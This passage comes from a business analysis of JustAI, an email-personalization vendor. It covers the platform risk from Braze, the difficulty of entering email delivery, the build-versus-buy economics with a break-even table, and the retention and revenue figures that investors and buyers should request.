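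But Braze now has reason to see JustAI as a rival, because JustAI competes with both Braze's delivery business and OfferFit. Braze has listed JustAI as a technology partner, and nothing suggests that it has restricted the connection. If it did, customers' emails could revert to their fallback wording, and JustAI's software would stop learning from new results. A customer that intends to stay on Braze should ask JustAI how much notice it would get of a restriction, and whether JustAI will keep developing the connection now that it would rather sell its own delivery.

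Delivery is also a hard business to enter. Gmail and other mailbox providers judge a sender partly by its sending history, so a company that changes systems usually has to increase its email volume gradually over several weeks. If the new system fails, no email goes out, whereas a failure in JustAI's older product would usually leave the original message in place.

According to JustAI's undated job advertisement, *Senior Platform Engineer*, the new engineer would handle retries and "exactly-once semantics", which ensure that a retry after a failure doesn't send somebody the same email twice. In the first quarter, the engineer might also design how the system isolates customers from one another and shares capacity among them, which suggests that JustAI had not settled these designs when it placed the advertisement. A customer considering JustAI's delivery should ask whether these designs are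 finished, and whether one large customer's campaign can delay other customers' password reminders.

For now, the cautious course is to keep the existing platform for essential messages and try JustAI's delivery on one campaign. Paying two suppliers costs more, but the customer can easily switch back.

### Building it in-house

A company could build the core of JustAI's product itself. It would need a general language model to draft variants, a table that stores sends and conversions for each variant, and a small service that picks one by Thompson sampling when the sending platform requests it. An engineer with an AI coding assistant could probably get a first version running in a day or two, and drafting 100 variants a month would cost a few dollars in model fees.

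Most of the cost comes later, because somebody has to match late conversions to the right email, keep a control group, record approvals and notice when the bandit has converged on a mediocre message. JustAI's failures involved its settings and monitoring, and an in-house team could repeat all of them. JustAI advertised its platform engineer job at $130,000 to $250,000 a year, so half of one engineer's time would cost $65,000 to $125,000 before benefits.

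Whether either option pays depends mainly on volume. Suppose that JustAI or the in-house system costs $60,000 a year, and each subscription brings in $60. The app then needs 1,000 extra subscriptions to break even:

| | The language-learning app | A company 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| New users a year | 240,000 | 4.8 million |
| Subscriptions at a 0.5% purchase rate | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| Lift needed to break even | 83% | 4.2% |

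If the app only wants to improve its welcome email, neither option makes sense. It should write two or three good versions and run an ordinary A/B test in its current sending platform. Some platforms also include a basic bandit, such as Braze's Intelligent Selection. The app would need many more campaigns, or large savings in staff time, to justify paying for JustAI.

The larger company could plausibly get a 4.2% lift. If it already has data engineers and only a few high-volume emails, it could start in-house with four variants, no segments and a large control group. It would then avoid much of the complexity that caused trouble at JustAI, keep its data, and learn how much there is to gain before signing a contract. Staff at Thumbtack have published their own experiments with a different bandit, so at least one JustAI customer has the skills to study these systems itself.

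Buying makes more sense for a company with dozens of campaigns, several languages and no spare engineers. It would be paying mostly for the approval screens, connections, monitoring and help from JustAI's staff, because the algorithm costs little by comparison. The buyer should make sure it can export its variants, assignment records and results, so it can still build its own system later.

### Figures to request

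Retention, the share of revenue that JustAI keeps from existing customers, would be better evidence about the product than the growth rate. Suppose ten customers each pay $20,000 a year, for a starting ARR of $200,000. A year later, three have left, five pay the same and two pay $100,000 each. The original ten now bring in $300,000, so net revenue retention is 150%. Gross retention, which ignores increases, is only 70%. If JustAI also signed $700,000 of new business, its ARR would have grown fivefold, to $1 million, even though three of its ten original customers left.

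JustAI's home page doesn't name Thumbtack, Outschool, Grammarly or BiggerPockets, although the company has published results for all four. It may have chosen to show other customers' logos, but an investor should ask whether these four are still paying customers.

An investor should request everything in the table below. A buyer may not get the financial figures, but can reasonably insist on the items in the last three rows.

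| Figure | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| ARR | Dollar amounts at the start and end of the fivefold growth, with dates and without pilots |
| Retention | Gross and net, by the year in which each customer signed |
| Concentration | Share of ARR from the three largest customers and from companies with ties to investors |
| Cash | Monthly spending and money left; $17 million lasts 34 months at $500,000 a month but 17 at $1 million |
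| Influenced revenue | The definition behind the $100 million, and the part measured against a control group |
| Staff time | Hours that JustAI's employees spend on a typical account each month |
| Delivery | Number of customers using JustAI's own service, with its outages, bounce rates and spam complaints |
| Lift on a holdout | Purchases per person in both groups, with counts and dates, for every customer that kept a holdout, including those with no gain |
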